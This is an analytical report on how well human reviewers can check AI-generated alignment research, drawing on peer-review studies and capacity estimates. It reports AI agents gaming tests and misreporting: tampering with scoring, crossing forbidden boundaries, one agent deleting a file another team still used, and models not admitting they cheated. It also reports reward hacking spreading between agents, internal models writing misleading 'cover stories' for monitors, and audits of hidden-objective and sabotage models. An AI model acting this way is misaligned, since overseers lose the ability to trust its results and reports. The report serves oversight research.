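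There are reasons to be careful with this result. It covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. One grader, David Africa, had argued a few months earlier that AI could not yet replace human judgement in alignment research. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Conferences also require originality and importance, so they can reject sound work. But the graders' complaints included basic problems with the evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could judge.

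The rejected papers also had some value. The agent working on personas found that training a model to imitate the style of a misaligned AI did not make it behave badly more generally. Africa thought this was significant because earlier experiments had suggested the opposite, and the finding would have been lost if a reviewer had simply rejected the paper.

Repeating the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. That agent did find a dataset with real-world changes, but it spent most of its credit in just over two days, leaving little for larger experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they planned follow-ups with it and other newer models. Developers have released several stronger models since August, so these two rejections are better evidence of what AI research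 was like in mid-2026 than of what the best current model can do.

### How much reviewing it took

Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them themselves. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it supports OpenAI's old prediction that reviewing alignment research would be easier than producing it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if developers reward agents only for results, since the agents may then find methods that work for reasons people can't follow.

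Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers in the shadow evaluations because the work required experts on the exact question and "days on the review". The agents' first versions were also so hard to understand that the researchers asked for a more readable rewrite, which Africa still found "dense and heavily hedged".

Reviewing effort may explain part of the gap between the two August studies. Chen and colleagues could keep the best of 150 attempts, while each shadow evaluation graded one paper. Opus 4.8 might have written a much better paper in 150 attempts, but someone would have had to find it. At two days per paper, reading them all would take 300 working days, more than a year of an expert's time. With a scoring program, getting one good result from an unreliable AI takes little reviewing effort. Without one, the AI's reliability matters far more.

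### How often newer models cheat

More recent evidence exists on cheating than on research quality. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The two models that cheated most often were Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

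Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported attempted cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs across five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. AISI considers these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The models did not always admit to cheating when asked. Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so its lower December figures don't establish that models have improved.

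Even a low rate of cheating can be a problem when researchers keep only the highest-scoring attempt. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time and makes 150 independent attempts, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is a cheat. At 4.1%, the chance is over 99%. Cheating often raises the score, so the attempts that reach a reviewer could contain a much larger share of cheats than the full set. Chen and colleagues mostly avoided this, and only one of the cheats they caught reached the top three for its failure.

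The attempts may not be independent, either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so at a rate of 94% after seeing a teammate get away with it. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems.

Automated alignment researchers often share their work. In one comparison on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues' agents scored 23.3% with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each condition was run only once. Such a forum could spread cheats as easily as good ideas. Checking code before it runs, as Chen and colleagues' monitors did, is probably safer than checking it afterwards, because a cheat that never produces a result is less likely to reach the other agents.

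Low cheating rates would not show that a model's research is sound. Kirgis and colleagues looked for cheating in their agents' code and logs and found no significant cases. The agents abandoned exciting claims when the evidence went against them. The agents' papers failed because of poor judgement, which Gray Swan's test does not measure.

### Signs of a backlog

Scientists in other fields already report that AI helps them produce ideas faster than they can test them. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time into more research. They also wanted more help verifying AI output. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Codreanu.

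These are scientists' own estimates, and an untested hypothesis is different from an unreviewed paper. A biologist may wait months for a laboratory experiment, while alignment researchers can run many of their experiments on a computer within hours. Their backlog is therefore more likely to build up at the next stage, when someone has to decide what the results mean.

Scientists seem to check ChatGPT's answers more when the work is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance by asking for a clarification or correction, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The messages don't capture checking done elsewhere, such as reading the original papers. Still, the pattern suggests that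 as people give AI more expert work, each piece will need more of an expert's attention.

### Several usefulness thresholds

How capable an AI must be before its alignment research is useful depends on the kind of research, because reliability and reviewing effort both vary so much between tasks.

The break-even model shows roughly how far apart the thresholds could be. Suppose a sound result is worth a week of an expert's time, so that V = 100 represents five working days. If a scoring program has done most of the sorting, a reviewer might spend about 25 minutes on an output, making C = 1. An open-ended paper might take two days, making C = 40. With the other numbers unchanged, low-stakes research is worth reviewing once 3% of outputs are sound in the first case and 46% in the second. For high-stakes research, the thresholds are 32% and 62%.

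If the odds that a piece of work is sound double with each step of capability, the low-stakes thresholds are more than four and a half steps apart. The real gap is probably larger, because the same AI is also less likely to produce sound work on open-ended questions.

Opus 4.8 was probably already above the threshold for suggesting training methods that people would retest before using, but below the threshold for open-ended papers, where experts spent days and got a few minor findings. An overall safety assessment probably has a still higher threshold, because it involves open-ended judgement, reviewers may share the same blind spots, and an error could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

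Developers can lower some thresholds by turning open-ended questions into ones with a score. Anthropic expects designing good evaluations to replace coming up with ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Carefully checking a benchmark may also be one of the best uses of a reviewer's time, because it improves the evidence for every method that agents test on that benchmark. A mistake in the benchmark would likewise affect the evidence for all of those methods. Nobody yet knows how to build a benchmark that reviewers could trust for some questions, such as whether a model would behave well given a real opportunity to do serious harm.

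## Would more expert reviewers catch more errors?

When no benchmark can separate good research from bad, the obvious remedy is to have more experts read it. Extra reviewers could read outputs that nobody would otherwise check, which helps only if a single expert is reasonably accurate. They could also give each output a second and third reading, but this catches more errors only if experts notice different ones.

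### When two committees judge the same paper

The NeurIPS conference has twice measured how much its reviewers agree. In 2014 it sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and rejected about half of those the other accepted.

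*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 882 papers submitted in 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014 and the number of reviewers had risen from about 1,500 to more than 8,000, yet the results were no less consistent. A field can apparently recruit many new reviewers without making its decisions more arbitrary.

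Much of the disagreement had little to do with errors. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about the split decisions, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. In other cases, the committees disagreed about the work's value. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method.

When the two committees disagreed on a paper, the conference accepted it unless one of them had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four papers for this reason, out of 302 that at least one committee had wanted to accept. More papers probably had fatal flaws, because both committees could miss the same one, and a reviewer who already thought a paper unoriginal had little reason to keep checking its proofs.

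Alignment reviewers who only have to decide whether a result is sound have fewer grounds for disagreement than conference reviewers, who also judge originality and importance. Picking the best few results from a large pile would be much closer to a lottery. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee chose 29 papers that it most wanted to highlight and the other chose 25, with just three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score comes from the paper and how much from the reviewer. They split each score into three parts:

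score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general generosity + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

After adjustment for each reviewer's general generosity, shared judgement and personal opinions contributed almost equally to the variation in scores, with variances of 1.28 and 1.27. If reviewers' personal opinions were independent, averaging more scores would gradually cancel them out. Shared judgement would account for 50% of the variation in one reviewer's score, 75% in the average of three reviewers' scores, and 86% in the average of six.

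Two committees with three reviewers each should then have produced average scores with a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55, so extra reviewers probably help less than this calculation implies.

Agreement between reviewers is also a poor measure of their accuracy. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but their decisions would be no good. To find out how often reviewers are right, researchers need papers whose errors they already know.

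### Planted errors

Medical journals have tested how many errors reviewers catch by planting errors in papers. Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, reports that 221 replied. The median reviewer found two errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. The trial, published in full as *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), also found that hiding the authors' identities did not improve reviews.

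Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested training in a larger BMJ trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, with 609 reviewers. They disguised three published reports of randomised trials and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then had a full day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a control group received neither. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

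In the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, or 24%. Reviewers who attended the training day found 2.96 (33%), and those with the package found 3.14 (35%). By the third paper, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight effect and did not recommend it.

Training looks more effective when judged by reviewers' recommendations. The papers were bad enough that reviewers should have recommended rejecting them. For the second paper, 76% of the control group did so, compared with 92% of those who had received the training package. For the third paper, the figures were 74% and 91%. Untrained reviewers were about three times as likely not to recommend rejection, and this difference lasted even though the difference in errors found did not.

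Training may simply have made reviewers stricter. The trial can't rule this out because it included no sound papers for them to reject by mistake.

Reviewers found some errors far more often than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the easiest to spot was biased randomisation, where researchers assign patients to treatments in a way that favours one group. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were especially unreliable at catching errors related to a study's context. This is worrying for alignment research, where much depends on whether a result carries over to other models.

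Alignment reviewers might do better than this for several reasons. The BMJ reviewers received no pay for the test papers and knew they were part of a study. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. They also couldn't repeat a clinical trial, whereas an alignment reviewer can often rerun an experiment.

However, randomised trials are among the most standardised kinds of research, and textbooks list what can go wrong with them. Many alignment experiments have no such list.

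These differences pull in opposite directions, and only a test on alignment research could show which matters more.

A day's training is also very different from years of expertise. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that links longer training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviewing, but their trial did not test longer training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* found only 22 randomised trials of ways to improve peer review at biomedical journals. Five tested training or feedback, and two tested adding a statistician, which is closer to what alignment research needs when a paper depends on a skill its usual reviewers lack.

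### Tests on alignment researchers

Most tests of alignment researchers have asked them to find something wrong with a model rather than with a paper. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed an automated grader would reward. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams discovered it. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. Giving reviewers better access may therefore catch more errors than adding reviewers.

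Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag two harmless ones. Because the test included harmless models, it measured false rejections as well as false acceptances. But five models are a very small sample, and Anthropic had not trained the three sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

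*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a test closer to peer review. Researchers would receive AI-generated safety research, or a model, without knowing it was faulty. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they would be unlikely to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author thinks the original design mostly doesn't work and is no longer seriously pursuing it. Nobody appears to have published results from such a test on alignment researchers.

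*Tampered ML* (2026) tests reviewers on machine learning more broadly. It shows them two versions of an experiment's design, one from a published paper and one with a planted flaw, and asks which is sounder. After they choose, they learn what the planted flaw was and judge whether it was real and important. This is easier than ordinary reviewing because the reviewer knows that one version is flawed and can compare it with the other. In a Redwood Research test of sabotaged machine-learning experiments, the best auditor found 42% of the planted flaws, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Sabotages Science, We Catch It Less Than Half the Time* (2026).

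Testing whether more reviewers catch more errors in alignment research need not be very expensive. Researchers could collect 40 outputs, plant one serious flaw in half of them, and have five people review each output for eight hours apiece. That would take 1,600 hours and cost $240,000 at $150 an hour, the rate that Chen and colleagues paid their human contributors. Including sound outputs would show whether reviewers who catch more flaws also reject more good work. The test would still depend on flaws that somebody knew how to plant, so the results might overstate how well reviewers would do on hard-to-supervise tasks.

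### How many reviews could the field supply?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time in 2025 on technical AI safety, which includes alignment research. The number had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 730 in 2026 and take more than three and a half years to double.

If 600 people each spent 10% of an 1,800-hour working year on reviewing, they would have 108,000 hours, enough for 13,500 reviews at eight hours each. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods in a single study, so nine studies of that size would exceed the field's yearly capacity even with one reviewer per method. Open-ended papers take longer to review. If three reviewers each spent two days on a paper, the field could check 2,250 papers a year.

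The estimate of 600 may be too low. It relies on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn and the author's intuition, and it counts only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. One commenter noticed that the author kept revising past years' figures upwards, and suggested the current total could be too low by 50% to 100%. That would raise capacity to about 20,000 to 27,000 reviews a year.

However, far fewer reviewers are suited to any particular paper. Someone who studies models' internal computations may be no better than a general machine-learning researcher at judging a proof about how rational agents behave.

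AI safety is gaining new people quickly. Research fellowships, which train people through supervised projects, expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a field of 600 people growing by 21% a year, which would add only about 130. Either the field is larger or growing much faster than estimated, or most graduates do not become full-time technical researchers. MATS may also place its graduates unusually well.

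Most fellowship graduates are junior, and organisations already struggle to find senior researchers to supervise them. Asking senior researchers to review more AI output would leave them less time for their own work and for training future reviewers. Ten per cent of 600 people's time equals 60 full-time researchers, more than *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts at any single organisation on its list.

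Junior researchers could take over some of the routine checking. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained early-career researchers using a structured online tool were better than medical journals' usual process at spotting reports that left out necessary information. The study suggests having these researchers check papers before they go to senior reviewers.

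In alignment, a fellow could check that a paper describes its training data, reports all its runs and draws conclusions about the models it tested. This would give a senior researcher more time to judge whether the experiment answered the question. But the medical study measured how well people spotted missing information, which is a different skill from noticing a bad inference in a complete report.

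### Paying reviewers

Most scientific reviewers work for free. A new publication, the Alignment Journal, plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One proposed formula starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. Reviewers would get paid whether or not they find a mistake, unlike people who look for errors to claim a bounty.

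The journal considers an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That comparison doesn't hold for AI-generated research, because a 48-hour run of Chen and colleagues' agents, at $4 an hour, costs about $190, less than the fee for one review. Even so, 13,500 reviews at $1,000 each would cost $13.5 million a year. AI companies could easily afford this, so the supply of qualified people is a tighter limit than money.

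There is little evidence yet that payment improves alignment reviews. The journal's organisers offered reviewers at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. The total came to about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell how much of the early speed came from the money and how much from the conference deadlines. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their feedback on the scheme.

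Evidence from medicine suggests that paying reviewers has a modest effect. In a trial at the journal *Critical Care Medicine*, offering $250 made people slightly more likely to agree to review. The reviews arrived about a day sooner but were not noticeably better. The Alignment Journal would pay more, and its formula gives a far larger bonus for an excellent review than for a fast one. This should discourage skimming, but somebody has to judge which reviews are excellent. An editor who can't see a subtle error in a paper will also struggle to tell which reviewer should have caught it.

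Payment also excludes some useful people. Many government researchers, including most at the UK AI Security Institute, can't accept the money, and neither can some foreign students. The journal plans to let them donate it to charity instead, but expects this to be a weaker incentive.

Finding the right reviewer may matter more than paying one. The journal lists submitted papers publicly so that researchers can volunteer to review those that interest them. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but editors will usually invite at most one of them. A volunteer who already works on a paper's exact topic needs less time to understand the paper and is more likely to notice a missing experiment. Editors will have to watch for volunteers who want to help a friend or block a rival.

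For each accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public "reviewer abstract" describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. Readers of a conventional journal learn only that a paper passed review. With a reviewer abstract, hundreds of readers benefit from one expert's day of work and learn which claims to treat carefully. ODYSSEY paid $100 for each abstract, and the organisers saw very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording.

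Rejected papers don't get a reviewer abstract. Since the journal requires authors to post a public preprint before submitting, an unsound paper can stay online after rejection without a warning, unless a reviewer chooses to post one.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. Its homepage lists papers under review and offers reviewers a bonus for early reviews. Philanthropic funders have paid for its first year. The journal is too new to have shown whether its reviews are faster or more accurate than others.

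The Alignment Journal will also review only part of the field. Its stated scope covers theoretical insight, rigorous studies of misalignment, and refutations of published results. It normally rejects new benchmarks, safety tests without a conceptual advance, and training methods whose main merit is a better score. Most of the methods that AI agents now produce would therefore not qualify. Expert reviewers will be directed to the conceptual work that automated scoring helps with least, but companies will have to find other reviewers for many of the safety tests they rely on.

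### Effects on the break-even point

In the break-even model, training mainly changes f, the false acceptance rate. If an output has a single serious flaw, and reviewers notice it as often as the BMJ's reviewers noticed an average major error in the second paper, f is 0.76 without training and 0.65 with the self-teaching package. With everything else at the values used earlier, the break-even point for high-stakes work falls from 65% to 61%, a reduction of 0.22 steps of capability.

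The BMJ reviewers' recommendations imply a much larger gain. If f falls from 0.24 to 0.08, as it did for papers with nine major errors, the break-even point falls from 38% to 20%, saving 1.3 steps. Some of that gain could be due to trained reviewers simply being stricter, but they would have to accept fewer than 39% of sound outputs, instead of 90%, to cancel it. Trained reviewers would therefore help more with an AI that makes many blatant mistakes than with one that makes a few subtle ones.

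Adding reviewers lowers f but raises C, the cost of reviewing an output. Under the assumptions in the table below, each reviewer costs 5 units and notices a serious flaw 30% of the time on average. The group rejects an output if anyone notices its flaw, and it still accepts 90% of sound outputs. The table covers two cases, one where all flaws are equally easy to notice and one where half are easier, so that each reviewer has a 55% chance of noticing an easier flaw and a 5% chance of noticing a harder one.

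| Reviewers per output | f, equally visible flaws | Break-even p | f, half of flaws hard to see | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 63% | 70% | 63% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% | 47% | 59% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% | 40% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 58% | 30% | 73% |

If all flaws are equally visible, five reviewers save about 0.9 of a step compared with one. If half are hard to see, three reviewers save about 0.2 of a step. Beyond three, the extra reviewing outweighs the extra errors caught. The BMJ results are closer to the second case, since reviewers noticed biased randomisation much more often than most other errors. For low-stakes work, a second reviewer isn't worthwhile even if all flaws are equally visible, because the break-even point rises from 12% to 16%.

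A larger pool of reviewers can also lower C. In the earlier example, a shortage of reviewers raised C from 5 to 25, and ending that shortage would save about 0.9 of a step for high-stakes work. But a field that grows by 21% a year is unlikely to end the shortage by recruitment alone. Companies would also have to limit how many outputs they send to reviewers, for instance by requiring each team of agents to submit only its best few.

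## What does open publication add?

An editor who recruits reviewers has to guess who will be able to spot a paper's mistakes. Open publication avoids this guess because anyone can read the paper, including people no editor would have thought to ask, such as a student who knows the dataset well or an engineer who runs the code and gets a strange result.

Open publication helps only if somebody reads the work closely. Ten close readers will probably catch a serious flaw that ten thousand people who read only the abstract would probably miss, as long as the ten don't share the same blind spots.

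### Where readers' attention goes

Most preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, receive no public comments. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* reports that, after seven and a half months on average, 7.3% of biology and medical preprints from 2020 had at least one comment. The median comment was 43 words long, and the comments mostly raised the kinds of criticisms and suggestions a peer reviewer might.

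*Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* covers 1,983 preprints with exactly one comment. The preprints' own authors wrote 31% of the comments. Of the rest, 42% included praise, 17% included criticism, and 12% were full reviews. Some readers email authors privately instead, so public comments understate how much checking happens.

A few papers get far more attention than the rest. Among the COVID-19 preprints covered by *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, a survey of antibodies in one California county drew 582 comments. The next most discussed preprint drew 149, and the ninth drew 56.

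The same is true after formal publication. The website PubPeer lets anyone comment on a published paper, anonymously if they wish. Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023), in *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review*, counted 51,882 publications with comments there, compared with about 157 million in a general index of research, or roughly one in 3,000. This count excludes another 47,633 publications whose only comment came from a single automated account.

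Making a paper free to read does not seem to attract critics by itself. Maddi and colleagues found that, within a discipline, free papers were 16% less common on PubPeer than in the literature as a whole. Prominence may matter more. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) finds that papers criticised in published comments tend to be highly cited. This is partly reassuring, because an error in an influential paper usually does more harm. But an overall safety assessment can depend on an obscure result that few people outside the company have reason to read.

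Alignment researchers publish much of their work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the more specialised Alignment Forum. A reply to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* estimates that LessWrong has about 40,000 logged-out visitors a week, 4,000 logged-in users and 400 people who comment.

Even work that readers like can go without a response. *Promising posts on AF that have fallen through the cracks* lists research posts with at least 20 points from readers' votes but no comments on the Alignment Forum. One, a mathematical post by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author, proposed a solution to a long-standing problem in the field and had no comments after more than five weeks. One reader had wanted to study it, but put it off because of the dense notation and then forgot. A separate project to give forum posts in-depth peer review ended because the researchers running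 it lacked the time.

Wide attention does not guarantee a careful check either. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published a widely discussed argument that reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, was becoming very inefficient. He estimated the numbers from charts whose axes had no values. Six months later, The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) noted that nobody had independently checked this chain of estimates, although one critic had challenged the broader argument and newer experiments had changed the evidence.

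Machine-learning researchers also seem to get less from public comments than they once did. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 people involved in the field's conferences. About 30% of authors said that comments from people other than their assigned reviewers had helped them improve a paper, compared with about 60% in a similar survey in 2013. When asked about commenting on other people's papers, 32% were not comfortable doing it at all and 44% would do it only anonymously.

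Publishing the official reviews may be more useful. About 75% of respondents said they sometimes found public reviews or comments helpful when reading other people's papers. Rao and colleagues also used AI to compare reviews from ICLR, which publishes all of them, with reviews from NeurIPS, which by default publishes only those of accepted papers. ICLR's reviews were about 6.5% more correct, though the two conferences differ in other ways that could explain this.

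### Two flaws that outsiders found

Chandna and colleagues challenged the finding by Wen and colleagues that RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They admired the paper and had set out to build on it, not to look for mistakes. They reran one of its experiments, in which a model answers a question about a story by choosing A or B and arguing for its choice, and got much the same result.

Chandna and colleagues then noticed that, after training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The partly trained model that Wen and colleagues had released also favored one letter, choosing B in 88.5% of cases. This prompted Chandna and colleagues to go through the code.

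Chandna and colleagues found that the program cut off each story after a few hundred words. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, did not receive the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

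The paper did not mention that the stories had been shortened, so even a careful reader of the paper alone would have missed this. Chandna and colleagues needed the code, the released model and a lot of computing. Each corrected run took about three days on eight specialised processors, and their academic budget allowed only one run at a time.

It also took a long time. The paper came out in September 2024. Chandna and colleagues contacted its lead author late that year and again in June 2025, and their critique appeared at ICLR in 2026, a year after the original did. By then, news outlets such as Gizmodo had long since reported the original finding.

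Wen and colleagues defend the design by arguing that real human raters also lack the time to check a long text, and that some other training systems shorten their inputs too. Their critics reply that the paper should have mentioned these choices. The dispute remains unsettled, but because the code is public, anyone can examine it and decide who is right.

Outsiders found a flaw much faster in a project by the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 Sakana announced an AI system that rewrites programs to run faster on graphics processors, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Within days a Twitter user spotted a problem in some of the programs. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), some of the results were bogus because the AI had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised to revise its paper, according to an update to *Sakana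 AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Sakana's claim of a hundredfold speed-up was unusually easy to check, because the programs were public and anyone with the right hardware could time them. A speed-up that large was also bound to attract sceptics. Most alignment claims are more like the one about RLHF, where a critic has to understand an experiment before noticing that something is wrong.

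We can't tell from these cases how often outsiders catch errors, because nobody knows how many they miss. But both critics worked from published code, which is one argument for requiring its release. Chandna and colleagues found the problem only because they wanted to use the work. Few people will try to build on most of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed, so errors in those methods could go unnoticed for much longer.

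### More papers for the same readers

arXiv is the largest preprint server, and AI researchers post much of their work there. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a limit of two new submissions per person per month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI.

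The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October (Jones, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the limit is working.

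arXiv has also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it, The Next Web reports. Its computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed them, according to The Decoder. That could affect conceptual alignment research, which often consists mainly of argument. SocArXiv, a server for social science, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says this was partly to ease the pressure on moderators.

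Conferences are growing just as quickly. ICLR received 1,007 submissions in 2018 and 7,404 in 2024, according to *The AI Review Lottery* (2024). *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counts 19,814 for 2026. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing AAAI's reviews tripled to 28,000 people.

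AAAI could expand its committee that quickly partly because there were many more researchers to ask. The submissions had 75,000 different authors, many of whom could review other people's papers. With automated researchers, the number of papers can grow without adding potential reviewers. One person running a thousand agents could submit as much work as a large university department but review only as much as one person.

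Preprint servers and forums have the added problem that they can't assign anyone to read a paper. Suppose outsiders have time for 3,000 close readings a year and choose papers at random. If the field publishes 1,000 papers, each gets an average of three readings and about 5% get none. If it publishes 10,000, the average falls to 0.3 and about 74% get none. If each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that anyone catches it falls from 59% to 9%.

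Readers would still find more flaws in total, since they would waste less time rereading the same papers, but far more flaws would go unnoticed. The real situation is probably worse, because readers concentrate on a few prominent papers and lose time sorting through the rest.

LessWrong tries to protect its readers' time by restricting AI-written text. Under its earlier policy, first-time contributors could not use any, and established users had to edit it heavily. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put text that an AI has written or substantially edited into labelled blocks. The site automatically rejects posts if the text outside those blocks scores too high on an AI detector. Code is exempt, as are facts and arguments that a person developed with AI's help and then wrote up.

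The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about a claim gains little from learning that an AI wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. Some established researchers objected. Neel Nanda, who studies models' internal computations, worried about having to label several popular posts written with substantial AI help, and said readers would take the label as a sign of low-quality work. The moderators replied that the detector had given those posts a score of zero, and that authors are often bad at judging whether AI text says what they mean.

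The rule limits how much AI research reaches the forum, because a person has to write up each result, which also gives that person a reason to understand it first. However, an AI detector measures style, so it will reject a valid paper written in an AI's usual style and pass a flawed one that a person has rewritten.

### What companies can't fully disclose

Outsiders need access to a model to rerun experiments on it. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

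This matters less for some kinds of research. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check that proof without access to the model, because the written proof contains everything they need. If Anthropic published evidence that the same model was honest, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's account of what the model did.

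Studying public models instead may not be good enough. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Public models may do this less, or not at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping it internal also makes it harder for outsiders to check.

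Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A company that fully explained how it made a model less deceptive might have to describe training data and methods that competitors could use to build more capable models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company left out a detail to keep it from competitors or to avoid embarrassment.

Other findings could help people misuse AI. A paper might need to include a working jailbreak to show that a safeguard fails, or describe exactly which kinds of sabotage a company's monitors miss. Publishing those details before the company has fixed the problem could do more harm than an undetected error in the paper.

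### Sharing with a few outsiders

Companies can let government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute examine research they can't publish. The institute doesn't sell AI models, can keep dangerous details secret, and can compare companies, as it did in its tests for cheating. But it has a limited number of experts, who already have a lot of other work. A government may also be reluctant to publicise bad news about an industry it wants to promote, and the public would have little way of knowing if it withheld any.

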